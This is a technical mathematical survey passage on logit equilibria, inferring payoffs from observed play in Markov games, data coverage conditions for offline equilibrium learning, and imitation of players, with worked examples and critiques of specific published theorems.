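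Theodore Turocy showed that the path may double back, in which case an algorithm has to raise the temperature for a while to stay on it. An algorithm that only lowers the temperature would have to jump to another equilibrium at the turn. Turning points don't occur above a certain temperature, which differs from game to game. Gemp and colleagues assume that the path neither turns nor branches, that its equilibria change at a limited rate as the temperature falls, and that gradient descent finds the right equilibrium from anywhere within some fixed distance. They prove that, under these assumptions and with exact gradients, lowering the temperature in small enough steps reaches the end of the path.

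In large games the algorithm has to estimate gradients from samples, which introduces a bias that grows as the temperature falls. In one example, a player has a safe action worth 0 and two risky ones that are each worth 1 or −2, depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes. The safe action is best on average, but a player who best-responds to a single sampled action always picks a risky one. With a logit response, the safe action gets a probability of 0.26 at temperature 1 and 0.34 at temperature 10, which makes it narrowly the most likely choice. The paper gives the second figure as 0.42, which these payoffs can't produce at any temperature. Gemp and colleagues have no convergence guarantee for the sampled version, although it found approximate equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each, which have more than a billion joint actions.

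The path may also end at the wrong equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it leads to both hunters hunting hare. The equilibrium near a joint stag hunt appears separately at a temperature of 0.32 and never joins the path, so even careful cooling can't reach it.

The matching game is one of the exceptions to the McKelvey–Palfrey theorem, because its path splits at a temperature of 0.5. One branch continues with random play, and the others lead to the two ways of matching. A payoff error of any size removes the split and connects the path to whichever match the error favours. Noise in the data then determines which match the path reaches, even though the payoffs are almost exactly right.

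With the misleading payoffs from the four-state counterexample, the equilibrium also splits into three branches, at a temperature of 3.24. An algorithm that keeps the two players' policies identical follows one branch to $(a_1,a_1)$, the observed play, where the Nash gap in the true game is zero. But below 3.24 this branch is unstable for players who keep adapting, and a small disturbance can push them onto one of the other two. There, one player eventually always chooses $a_1$ while the other chooses at random. The true Nash gap is then 5.5 or 6 at $\gamma=0.9$, depending on which player randomises, and 50.5 or 51 at $\gamma=0.99$. These gaps are half of what training could produce without regularisation, and they still grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

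An analyst with a record of play can also choose the approximate equilibrium closest to the observed policies. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) turns the search for an equilibrium into minimising a loss that can be estimated from samples without bias. It uses a small entropy bonus to keep every probability positive and bounds the Nash gap that the bonus causes. Other aims can be added to the loss, such as closeness to the observed policies. In the stag hunt, this would select the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag, which cooling misses.

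## Proofs about inferring payoffs from entropy-regularised play

Entropy regularisation also changes what an analyst can learn from observed play. If a hunter at a Nash equilibrium always hunts stag, the analyst learns only that stag is at least as good as hare. A logit player hunts each some of the time, and the analyst can infer from the proportions how much better one is than the other. In two-player zero-sum games, this is enough for training on the inferred payoffs to reproduce the observed play if the environment is unchanged. In other games, inferred payoffs can fit logit play perfectly and still have equilibria whose Nash gap in the true game is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

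### Inverting the logit formula

Write $\mu$ for the first player's policy and $\nu$ for the second's. The logit formula makes $\mu(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)Q(s,a,b)\right)$, where $Q$ is the first player's. The denominator is the same for every action, and it equals $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$, where $V(s)$ is the player's value in state $s$ with bonuses included. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives

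$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)$$

$Q$ is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. Moving the second part to the right leaves

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

The left-hand side is the payoff from action $a$, averaged over the opponent's observed mix. The analyst can estimate $\mu$, $\nu$ and $P$ from data, and we assume for now that they know $\lambda$. They don't know $V$, and the observed play doesn't restrict it. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single agent, every choice of $V$ gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. The same holds here once the opponent's policy is fixed.

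In a one-round game, $V$ is a constant and drops out when we compare two actions:

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\big[R(a,b)-R(a',b)\big]=\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a')}$$

Suppose a hunter at temperature 1 chooses hare 62% of the time against a partner who hunts stag half the time. The formula gives hare an average payoff about 0.5 higher than stag's. That is correct for the stag hunt, where hare is worth 3 and stag 2.5 against this partner. But stag's average payoff would also be 2.5 if its payoff were 2.5 whatever the partner did, or 1 with the partner's help and 4 without it.

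### The feasible payoffs

Lemma 3.6 of Freihaut and Ramponi turns the equation into a recipe for every feasible payoff function. Call the right-hand side of the equation $K(s,a)$. Choose any $V$, choose the player's payoffs freely against all but one of the opponent's actions, and compute the payoff against the remaining action $b$ from

$$R(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)}\Big[K(s,a)-\sum_{b'\ne b}\nu(b'\mid s)\,R(s,a,b')\Big]$$

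The first player has $|S||A||B|$ unknown payoffs. Their play gives $|S||A|$ equations, but these also contain $|S|$ unknown values $V(s)$, so the play removes $|A|-1$ degrees of freedom per state. That is one out of four when each player has two actions, and nine out of a hundred when each has ten.

A deterministic Nash equilibrium also imposes $|A|-1$ conditions per state, one for each alternative to the observed action, but these are inequalities, whereas logit play gives exact differences. Neither kind of play separates a player's payoffs against one opponent action from those against another. A player with no choices reveals nothing about its payoffs, so in the T/B game no record of play contains any information about player 2's payoff $M$, which is lost under the wrong policy.

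### How estimation errors spread

In practice the analyst works with estimates $\hat\mu$, $\hat\nu$ and $\hat P$. Theorem 3.7 of Freihaut and Ramponi bounds the resulting payoff error for payoffs between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$:

$$|R-\hat R|\le\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\lambda\,|\log\mu-\log\hat\mu|+\gamma\max_{b'}\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)V(s')\Big|+R_{\max}\sum_{b'}|\nu-\hat\nu|\Big)$$

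The three terms in brackets come from errors in the player's own policy, the dynamics and the opponent's policy. (The version in the appendix has an extra factor of 2.)

The proof shows only that, for each true payoff function, some member of the estimated feasible set is close to it. The theorem reads as though it applied to every inferred payoff function. That can't be right, because the right-hand side is zero with perfect data, which would imply that only one payoff function is feasible. The proof constructs the close member by copying $V$ and the free payoffs from the true function, which an analyst who doesn't know that function can't do.

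The proof also leaves out a term, because a wrong $\hat\nu$ distorts the predicted next state as well as the average payoff. And the division by $\nu\hat\nu$ is unnecessary. Instead of adjusting the payoff against one opponent action, we can add the same correction $c(s,a)$ to the true payoffs against all of them. The correction that makes them fit the estimated play satisfies

$$|c(s,a)|\le\lambda\,|\log\hat\mu-\log\mu|+\gamma\max_b\Big|\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)V(s')\Big|+\max_b|Q(s,a,b)|\sum_b|\hat\nu-\nu|$$

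This gives a nearby feasible payoff function without dividing by any small probability, if the inferred payoffs are allowed to exceed the original range by up to $|c|$.

### The smallest action probability

Theorem 3.9 turns the error bound into a number of samples. It assumes a simulator, and that both players choose every action with probability at least $\Delta_{\min}$ in every state. To achieve accuracy $\varepsilon$, the analyst then needs a number of samples of order

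$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}$$

ignoring logarithms. The product $|A||B|$ becomes a product over all players in larger games, so the requirement grows exponentially with their number.

The factor $\Delta_{\min}^{-4}$ can be far larger than the rest of the formula. A small $\lambda$ makes $\Delta_{\min}$ small, because players at a low temperature rarely choose the worse actions. Freihaut and Ramponi remark the opposite, that a small $\lambda$ makes $\Delta_{\min}$ large. If two actions differ in value by 1, the worse one has probability $1/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$. At $\lambda=0.25$ that is 0.018, and $\Delta_{\min}^{-4}$ is about 9.6 million. For a game with four states, two actions each, $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the rest of the formula comes to about 130,000, so the product is over a trillion samples, before any constants.

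Markov games can be much worse, because one choice may affect all later payoffs. If the better action earns 1 more per step for ever, its value is 10 higher at $\gamma=0.9$, and a player at temperature 0.25 chooses the worse action with probability $4\times10^{-18}$.

The fourth power comes from the unnecessary division by $\nu\hat\nu$. The printed argument also adds a bound on $1/(\nu\hat\nu)$ where it should multiply by that bound, and correcting this would give a sixth power in one term. With the uniform correction, small probabilities matter only through $\log\hat\mu$. After $N$ observations, the error in the logarithm of a small probability $\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt{\mu N}$, so the number of observed choices needed grows as $\lambda^2/\Delta_{\min}$. At $\lambda=0.25$, the factor $1/\Delta_{\min}$ is 56.

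Payoffs are hard to estimate when the temperature $\lambda$ is either low or very high. Estimating a payoff difference of 1 between two actions with a standard error of 0.05 takes about $\lambda^2/(0.05^2\,\mu(1-\mu))$ observed choices, where $\mu$ is the probability of the worse action.

| Temperature | Probability of the worse action | Choices needed | $\Delta_{\min}^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 88,000 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
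| 0.25 | 0.018 | 1,400 | 9.6 million |
| 0.42 | 0.085 | 910 | 19,500 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 160,000 | 20 |

At temperature 0.1, the analyst waits a long time before seeing the worse action. At temperature 10, the player picks both actions almost equally often, and the formula multiplies any sampling error in the log-odds by 10. The best temperature for the analyst is about 0.42 times the payoff difference.

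### Exploitability in the regularised game

As Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge, the accuracy $\varepsilon$ in Theorem 3.9 measures exploitability in the regularised game rather than a Nash gap. This exploitability is the most a player could gain from deviating when entropy bonuses count as payoff.

To bound the Nash gap, we can add the earlier bound for an exact logit equilibrium to $\varepsilon$, much as Gemp and colleagues do for one-round games:

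$$\text{Nash gap}\le\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda\log\max_i|A_i|}{1-\gamma}$$

With two actions, $\lambda=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the second term is 1.7, and more data can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ reduces it but also makes the worse actions exponentially rarer in the data. Halving the second term requires halving $\lambda$, which roughly squares a small $\Delta_{\min}$.

Even this bound is not guaranteed to hold for the feasible payoffs an algorithm returns, because Theorem 3.9 compares feasible sets in the same way as Theorem C.12.

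### Payoffs that fit logit play and still mislead

A game with one state and two actions per player shows how much this matters. Suppose the temperature is 1 and both players truly get −1 when their actions match and 0 when they differ. The only logit equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Now suppose the analyst infers +4 for a match instead of −1. Against a random opponent, both actions still have the same expected payoff, so random play is also a logit equilibrium of the inferred game, and the inferred payoffs fit the observed play perfectly.

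| | True game | Inferred game |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff for a match | −1 | +4 |
| Each player's payoff for a mismatch | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the first action, in each logit equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979 |

The inferred game rewards coordination and has a unique equilibrium only above a threshold temperature of 2. At temperature 1 it has two equilibria besides random play, and in each of them both players favour the same action, choosing it 97.9% of the time. In the true game, players following these policies almost always match, and either could gain 0.94 by switching. The Nash gap in a single round of the true game cannot exceed 1. If the game repeats forever, the gap is 9.4 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 94 at $\gamma=0.99$. Players who keep adapting would probably reach one of these two equilibria, because random play is unstable in the inferred game below the threshold.

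Freihaut and Ramponi argue that logit play avoids the misleading payoffs found with Nash equilibria, partly because logit players explore more of the game. Exploration in this example is as thorough as it could be, since each joint action occurs in a quarter of all rounds. But the analyst sees choices, not payoffs, and the choices depend only on an average. The example also doesn't need play to be exactly random, because small changes to either payoff table move all of these equilibria only slightly.

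### What uniqueness repairs

The true game in this example has a unique logit equilibrium, but the inferred game does not. Suppose an analyst knows that the true game is a two-player zero-sum game and considers only zero-sum payoffs. If the bonuses also sum to zero, the observed play is the only logit equilibrium of every feasible inferred game. Training at the same temperature then returns the observed play, however wrong the inferred payoffs are.

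One choice of payoffs achieves the same in any Markov game, zero-sum or not:

$$\hat R_i(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the observed policy. This is the recipe of Lemma 3.6 with $V=0$ and payoffs that ignore the opponents. In each state, a player who follows some other policy $\pi_i'$ gets an average payoff, bonus included, of $-\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi_i'$ from $\pi_i$. That is zero if the two policies agree there and negative otherwise. Each player therefore does best by repeating their observed policy, whatever the others do.

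These are the logit version of the copying payoffs, and they have the same weakness once the environment or an opponent changes.

Knowing that the game is zero-sum doesn't remove this weakness. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the logit equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and they would do the same if the roles were reversed or the stakes were a hundred times larger. If the second player is replaced by someone who always chooses heads, a first player trained on the reversed payoffs at temperature 0.25 chooses tails, and so loses, more than 99.9% of the time.

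### Identifying payoffs from several opponents or environments

A second opponent would have exposed the error in the matching example. Against someone who chooses the first action 80% of the time, a player who loses 1 by matching chooses that action 35% of the time at temperature 1, while a player who gains 4 chooses it 92% of the time. Each opponent policy gives the analyst one average payoff difference for each pair of the player's actions. In a one-round game, the analyst therefore needs as many linearly independent opponent policies as the opponent has actions. Liu and Lin's count extends this to games with several states, where the analyst must also work out $V$.

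A second environment can settle $V$ without a change of opponent. Freihaut and Ramponi adapt a single-agent result that Paul Rolland and colleagues published in 2022. Suppose that a player has the same average payoffs in two environments with different dynamics, and that the analyst observes the player's logit policies $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in them. Let $P_{1,a}$ and $P_{2,a}$ hold the transition probabilities under action $a$, averaged over the opponent's mix. Setting the two expressions for the average payoff equal gives, for every action,

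$$(I-\gamma_1P_{1,a})V_1-(I-\gamma_2P_{2,a})V_2=\lambda\,(\log\mu_2(a)-\log\mu_1(a))$$

These are $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every payoff does not change any choice. If the matrix formed by stacking the rows $[\,I-\gamma_1P_{1,a}\;\; I-\gamma_2P_{2,a}\,]$ over all actions has rank $2|S|-1$, the analyst can recover the average payoffs up to that constant.

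The analyst can check this condition with estimated dynamics. If each estimated transition matrix is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the true matrices meet the condition whenever the estimated stack's second-smallest singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. For two actions, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is 0.018.

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that a change of opponent can replace a change of environment, since it alters the transitions a player faces. But the theorem requires the player's average payoffs to stay the same, which they do if the opponent's actions affect only the next state. In the stag hunt they change, because hunting stag has a higher average payoff when the partner hunts it more often. Changing the dynamics while keeping the opponent fixed avoids this problem, but then one can infer only the player's average payoffs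 against that opponent.

### Separable payoffs

Stronger assumptions about the form of the payoffs allow an analyst to recover more. Payoffs are separable if they split into a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's:

$$R_1(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b)$$

The prisoner's dilemma fits this form. Defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 2 to the other player's. At temperature 0.5, each player cooperates 12% of the time, and the logit formula gives $0.5\times\log(0.88/0.12)\approx1$ as the advantage of defecting. An analyst who knows the payoffs are separable can conclude that defecting has this same advantage against a cooperator. That rules out the inferred payoffs that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

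However, the assumption excludes every one-round game in which a player's best action depends on what the opponent does, including the stag hunt, Chicken and matching pennies.

In a separable Markov game, observing a player in two environments with the same opponent gives $R_A$ up to a constant, according to Proposition F.4 of Freihaut and Ramponi. Strictly, it gives only the sum of $R_A(s,a)$ and the average of $R_B(s,b)$ over that opponent's actions, and that average can differ from state to state.

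Proposition F.5 is meant to recover both parts by using different opponents in the two environments. It requires a matrix with $|S|(|B|+1)$ columns to have rank $|S|(|B|+1)-1$. No game can meet this requirement if the analyst observes only two opponents. Suppose the payoffs change so that, in every state, the player receives on average an extra 1 per step against the second opponent and nothing extra against the first. The player can't affect this bonus, so their behaviour against both opponents stays the same. Such a change is possible whenever the opponents' policies differ in every state, and it is a second degree of freedom besides the overall constant. If the opponents behave identically in some state, the data can't separate the effects of their individual actions there, so there is still a second degree of freedom. This ambiguity can matter against a third opponent, because the extra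 payoff may then vary between states and change which states the player prefers to reach.

### Payoffs built from known features

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* makes the problem smaller by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the travel time and cost of a route. In a two-player zero-sum game, both players' choices carry information about the same payoff table. If they have $m$ and $n$ actions, their log-odds supply $m+n-2$ linear equations for the weights:

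$$X\theta=\lambda y$$

Here $\theta$ lists the weights, $y$ lists the log-odds of each action relative to a reference action, and $X$ contains the corresponding differences in features, averaged over the other player's mixed strategy. The play determines the weights uniquely if and only if $X$ has rank $d$. If each player has ten actions, an analyst can therefore recover at most 18 weights, although the payoff table has 100 entries.

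Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that the payoffs can be recovered. In matching pennies with only the size of the stake unknown, there are two equations for one weight. But heads and tails are equally good against a random opponent at any stake, so both entries of $X$ are zero and the stake can't be recovered. A constant feature always produces a column of zeros, so the method works only if the features leave it out. The choice of features, rather than the data, then determines the overall level of the payoffs.

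If the rank condition holds, the analyst estimates both policies by counting actions and then solves the equations by least squares. The sum of squared errors in the payoff table shrinks at a rate of $(m^2+n^2)/N$ for $N$ observed rounds. The constant factor in this rate depends on the smallest action probability, so rare actions make the error bound worse here too.

If the condition fails, the method replaces the single estimate with the set of all weight vectors, up to some maximum size, that satisfy the estimated equations to within a tolerance. With a suitable tolerance that shrinks as $1/N$, this set contains every feasible weight vector with high probability, and its distance from the true feasible set shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. An analyst can then check whether a conclusion holds for every weight vector in the set, rather than only for one chosen arbitrarily.

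The extension to Markov games assumes a fixed last round. In each round, the analyst recovers $Q$ from the players' choices, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the payoff. An ambiguity in a later round therefore carries back to earlier ones, and a round's payoffs are unique only if the rank condition holds in that round and all later ones. A variant also describes the policies with features and fits them by maximum likelihood. It can use observations from other states to estimate play in a rarely visited one, but its guarantee covers the average error over the states visited during play, not the worst-case error.

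### When the temperature is unknown

All of these results assume that the analyst knows the temperature $\lambda$. Real players don't report it, and the analyst can't infer it from their choices, because the logit formula depends only on payoffs divided by temperature. A player who picks the better of two actions 98.2% of the time may face a payoff difference of 1 at temperature 0.25, or of 4 at temperature 1. The same ambiguity arises in Markov games, because the entropy bonuses in future values also scale with the temperature.

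Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this by assuming that the analyst knows the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|=C$. Least squares applied to $X\theta=\lambda y$ gives an estimate $\hat w$ of the ratio $\theta/\lambda$. The known length then separates the two:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{C}{\|\hat w\|},\qquad\hat\theta=\hat\lambda\,\hat w$$

Their Theorem 4.4 states that this identifies both $\theta$ and $\lambda$ if and only if $X$ has rank $d$ and the players don't choose uniformly at random. The second condition follows from the first, because a matrix of full column rank turns non-zero weights into non-zero log-odds, so play can't be uniform. The errors in both estimates shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, the same rate as when the temperature is known. Virk and colleagues prove this rate for Markov games when the analyst knows the dynamics.

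If the rank condition fails, many pairs of weights and temperatures remain feasible even when the length is known. The method then returns a confidence set. This set also requires an upper limit on the temperature, because sampling errors in the log-odds matter more when the temperature is high.

The assumed length $C$ sets the unit of measurement, and the analyst can't check it against the data. If $C$ is too large by a factor of four, the inferred weights and temperature are both four times too large, but the relative importance of the features is still correct. Training at the inferred temperature gives the same policies for any $C$, because payoffs and temperature scale together. But if the analyst trains at a temperature chosen for other reasons, say 0.25, payoffs that are four times too large have the same effect as the true payoffs at 0.0625. Any Nash gap calculated from the inferred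 payoffs is also four times too large. To set the scale correctly, the analyst needs outside information, such as a toll whose value to the players is known in money.

In general-sum games, each player can have a different temperature, so one known payoff fixes only one player's scale. An analyst can then learn what each player prefers and how strongly, relative to that player's own randomness, but not whether a change helps one player more than it harms another.

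## Proofs about data: what the observations must cover

To tell whether a set of policies is an equilibrium, an analyst must know what each player would get by deviating. Records of equilibrium play contain little information about this, no matter how many the analyst collects, because nobody deviates in them and they omit states that play reaches only after a deviation.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, construct a three-state game with this problem. In a simplified version, the entry game, player 2 first decides whether to stay out or enter. If player 2 stays out, both players get nothing forever. After entry, player 1 chooses L or R at every step, winning 0.5 from player 2 with L and losing 1 to player 2 with R. In equilibrium, player 1 would choose L after entry, so player 2 stays out and the record contains no choices between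 L and R.

The data would look the same if the payoffs of L and R were swapped. Any policy an algorithm gives player 1 will, in one of the two versions, pick the losing action at least half the time and so lose at least 0.25 per step on average. If the trained player 2 stays out, as in the data, it could gain at least $0.25\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by entering. That is 2.25 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 24.75 at $\gamma=0.99$.

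### Unilateral coverage

A log is more useful if it includes payoffs and some play away from equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows how much of this play is needed. For a single agent, a log that covers the optimal policy is enough. For two players in a zero-sum game, the log must cover every state and joint action that can arise when one player follows an equilibrium policy and the other does anything, a condition called unilateral coverage.

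Unilateral coverage requires much less than a complete log. In a one-round, two-player game with ten actions each and a deterministic equilibrium, it involves only 19 of the 100 joint actions: the equilibrium itself and the 18 in which one player deviates from it. To measure the quality of the coverage, Cui and Du divide how often a unilateral deviation would produce a given state and joint action by how often the log contains that combination. The largest such ratio is $C^*$, which is 19 if the log is spread evenly over the 19 joint actions.

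A pair of games shows that nothing weaker will do. The table gives player 1's payoff, which player 2 tries to minimise.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The log contains no observations of $(a_2,b_1)$ but any number of observations of the other three joint actions. In game 1 the only equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, and in game 2 it is $(a_2,b_2)$. In both games, the log covers the equilibrium and every deviation from it except $(a_2,b_1)$.

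Cui and Du add up the two players' gains from deviating, which gives a total gap between one and two times the Nash gap. Suppose the trained policies choose $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ with probability $q$. The total gap is at least $0.5-0.25(p+q)$ in game 1 and at least $0.25(p+q)$ in game 2. These bounds sum to 0.5, so the total gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, no matter how large the log is.

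Zhong and colleagues found a similar condition at the same time, for games described by linear functions of known features. According to Cui and Du, Zhong and colleagues show that learning can fail without unilateral coverage, but not that it fails under every weaker condition.

### Pessimistic value estimates

Unilateral coverage leaves many joint actions unobserved. In the entry game, the log has to include player 2 entering and player 1 answering with L, but it need not include R. A model fitted to this log might assign R a payoff of 0.8. A player 1 trained on that estimate would choose R and lose 1 at every step.

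Cui and Du, and Zhong and colleagues, prevent this with pessimistic value estimates. Cui and Du's algorithm keeps two tables of estimated values, one with a margin subtracted from every estimate and one with the margin added. The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Player 1's policy comes from an equilibrium of the lower table and player 2's from an equilibrium of the upper one, so each player assumes the worst about anything the log doesn't cover. In the entry game, player 1 assumes that R is bad and chooses L, while player 2 assumes that R is good for player 1 and stays out.

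The reason this works is easiest to see in a one-round game. Let $r$ be the true payoffs, $\underline r\le r$ the lower table and $\underline\mu$ the policy player 1 takes from it. Let $\mu^*$ be player 1's true equilibrium policy, which secures the value $V^*$, and let $\tilde\nu$ be the opponent's best reply to $\mu^*$ in the lower table. Then

$$\min_\nu r(\underline\mu,\nu)\;\ge\;\min_\nu\underline r(\underline\mu,\nu)\;\ge\;\underline r(\mu^*,\tilde\nu)\;\ge\;V^*-\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\tilde\nu}\big[r-\underline r\big]$$

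The first step holds because no payoff in the lower table exceeds the true one, the second because $\underline\mu$ is player 1's safest policy in that table, and the third because $\mu^*$ earns at least $V^*$ against any policy of player 2. Player 1's shortfall is therefore at most the average amount by which the lower table understates the payoff when player 1 follows $\mu^*$ and player 2 plays some other policy. Unilateral coverage guarantees data on those joint actions.

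For a Markov game with $H$ steps, $|S|$ states and $n$ recorded runs, Cui and Du bound the total gap by a quantity of order $\sqrt{C^*|S||A||B|H^3/n}$, ignoring logarithms. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The algorithm doesn't require $C^*$ as an input.

Pessimism doesn't make up for missing coverage. With enough data, the algorithm ends up at $(a_1,b_2)$ in the pair of games above, and the total gap there is 0.5 in both games. Choosing every action with probability one half would give a total gap of 0.25.

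### Whether regularisation weakens the condition

Several 2026 papers study games that penalise each player for departing from a fixed reference policy, as researchers also do when training language models on human preferences. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. With a uniform reference, this is equivalent to entropy regularisation.

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove that pessimism is unnecessary in regularised one-round zero-sum games. Their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the regularised equilibrium of the fitted game. In the proof, errors at joint actions where both players depart from equilibrium cancel, so only errors averaged over one player's equilibrium policy remain. The same cancellation makes the logit equilibrium unique in zero-sum games.

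The data requirement for a small regularised gap also falls. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, give the simplest argument, which covers any number of players. Let $q$ list the true expected payoffs of one player's actions against the other players' trained policies, and $\hat q$ the estimated ones. The most that the player can get, penalty included, is

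$$F(q)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$$

The slope of $F$ at $\hat q$ is the trained policy $\hat\pi$. The player's gain from deviating is therefore the error in a straight-line approximation of $F$:

$$F(q)-F(\hat q)-\sum_a\hat\pi(a)\big(q(a)-\hat q(a)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between $q$ and $\hat q$. With an error of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, this is 0.0005, compared with 0.02 from the $2\varepsilon$ bound for unregularised games. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the regularised gap shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

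This advantage disappears if the aim is a small Nash gap in the original game. Guaranteeing a Nash gap of $\alpha$ requires a temperature of order $\alpha$, as with the entropy bonus. The error must then also be of order $\alpha$, which takes about $1/\alpha^2$ samples, the same as without regularisation.

Regularisation does not reduce the coverage needed either. Zhang and colleagues still assume unilateral coverage of the regularised equilibrium, in which players give positive probability to every action that the reference policy allows. If nothing is known about the form of the payoffs, the log must therefore include every joint action that the reference policy allows. In the entry game, ordinary unilateral coverage does not require data on R, but the regularised version does, because a logit player 1 sometimes chooses R.

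Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium with the known reference policy, so their log must cover every case in which one player deviates and all others follow the reference. This condition can be checked before training, but it isn't weaker. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an action's equilibrium probability and its reference probability differ by at most a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$ in either direction, so a log that covers deviations from one also covers deviations from the other. If the reference gives every action some probability, the log must contain every joint action. The proof that uniformly accurate payoffs are safe already covers that case.

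Relying on the reference introduces a factor of $e^{m/\lambda}$ into the error bound for $m$ players. For two players with two actions each and a target Nash gap of 0.1, a temperature $\lambda$ of about 0.07 is low enough, and the factor is then about a trillion. This is a worst case, because if the log is spread evenly over the four joint actions, no policy produces any of them more than four times as often as it appears in the log.

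Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, set out to extend the $1/n$ rate to games with many steps. Their main theorem has a side condition that rearranges to

$$\frac1\lambda+\log\frac1{p_{\min}}\le\frac1{4H^2}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. If the reference randomises anywhere, $p_{\min}$ is at most one half, so the left-hand side exceeds 0.69 while the right-hand side is at most 0.25. Only deterministic references can meet the condition, and a learner restricted to the actions of a deterministic reference can return nothing but that reference. As printed, the theorem therefore leaves the useful cases unproved.

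### Copying the players instead

Imitation learning copies the observed policies without inferring payoffs. For a single agent, *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that a copying error of $\epsilon$ per step leads to a loss of order at most $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. The loss can grow with the square of $T$ because one early mistake can take the agent to unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes. A perfect copy acting alone loses nothing because it never reaches those states, but in a game another player can take it there.

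This is why Tang and colleagues, who gave the routing app example, say that value is easy to match but that regret, the gain from deviating, is hard to match. If every state and joint action occurs as often under the copied policies as in the data, every player gets the same value as before, whatever the payoffs are.

Bergerault and colleagues, in *Matching Multiple Experts*, separate the cases. They call the observed players experts and assume that these play a Nash equilibrium.

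| What the copy matches exactly | States the experts visit | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| States and joint actions | All | 0 |
| States only | All | $\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$ in a three-state game |
| States and joint actions | Some | Of order $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ in a constructed game |

In the first case, dividing the frequency of a joint action in a state by the frequency of that state gives the experts' policies there. Every state has a positive frequency, so the copied policies are identical to the experts' and have the same Nash gap of zero. Copying therefore requires data on the experts' choices in every state, but not on the payoffs of the actions they rejected.

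The second case concerns methods that match only the states. In the three-state game, both players receive the same payoff. They get −1 whenever their actions differ and 2/3 per step on average if both always choose $a_1$, as the experts do. Play also passes through the three states equally often if player 1 always chooses $a_1$ and player 2 always chooses $a_2$, so matching only the states doesn't separate these policies from the experts'. Player 2 would gain 5/3 per step by switching to $a_1$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the gap is 16.7, out of a possible 20.

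The third case adapts a construction by Tang and colleagues. In the version Bergerault and colleagues print, the first state off the experts' path has a payoff of 1, so the experts could gain by visiting it and aren't at an equilibrium. Setting that payoff to zero should fix the example. The entry game is another example. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, copies observed frequencies and chooses at random in states without data. After entry, a cloned player 1 therefore picks L and R equally often, which gives the gap of 2.25 found earlier.

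### How many records copying needs

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, bound the total gap of behavioural cloning in two-player zero-sum games. With $N$ recorded games and probability at least $1-p$, it is at most

$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|\log^2(2|S|/p)}{N}}$$

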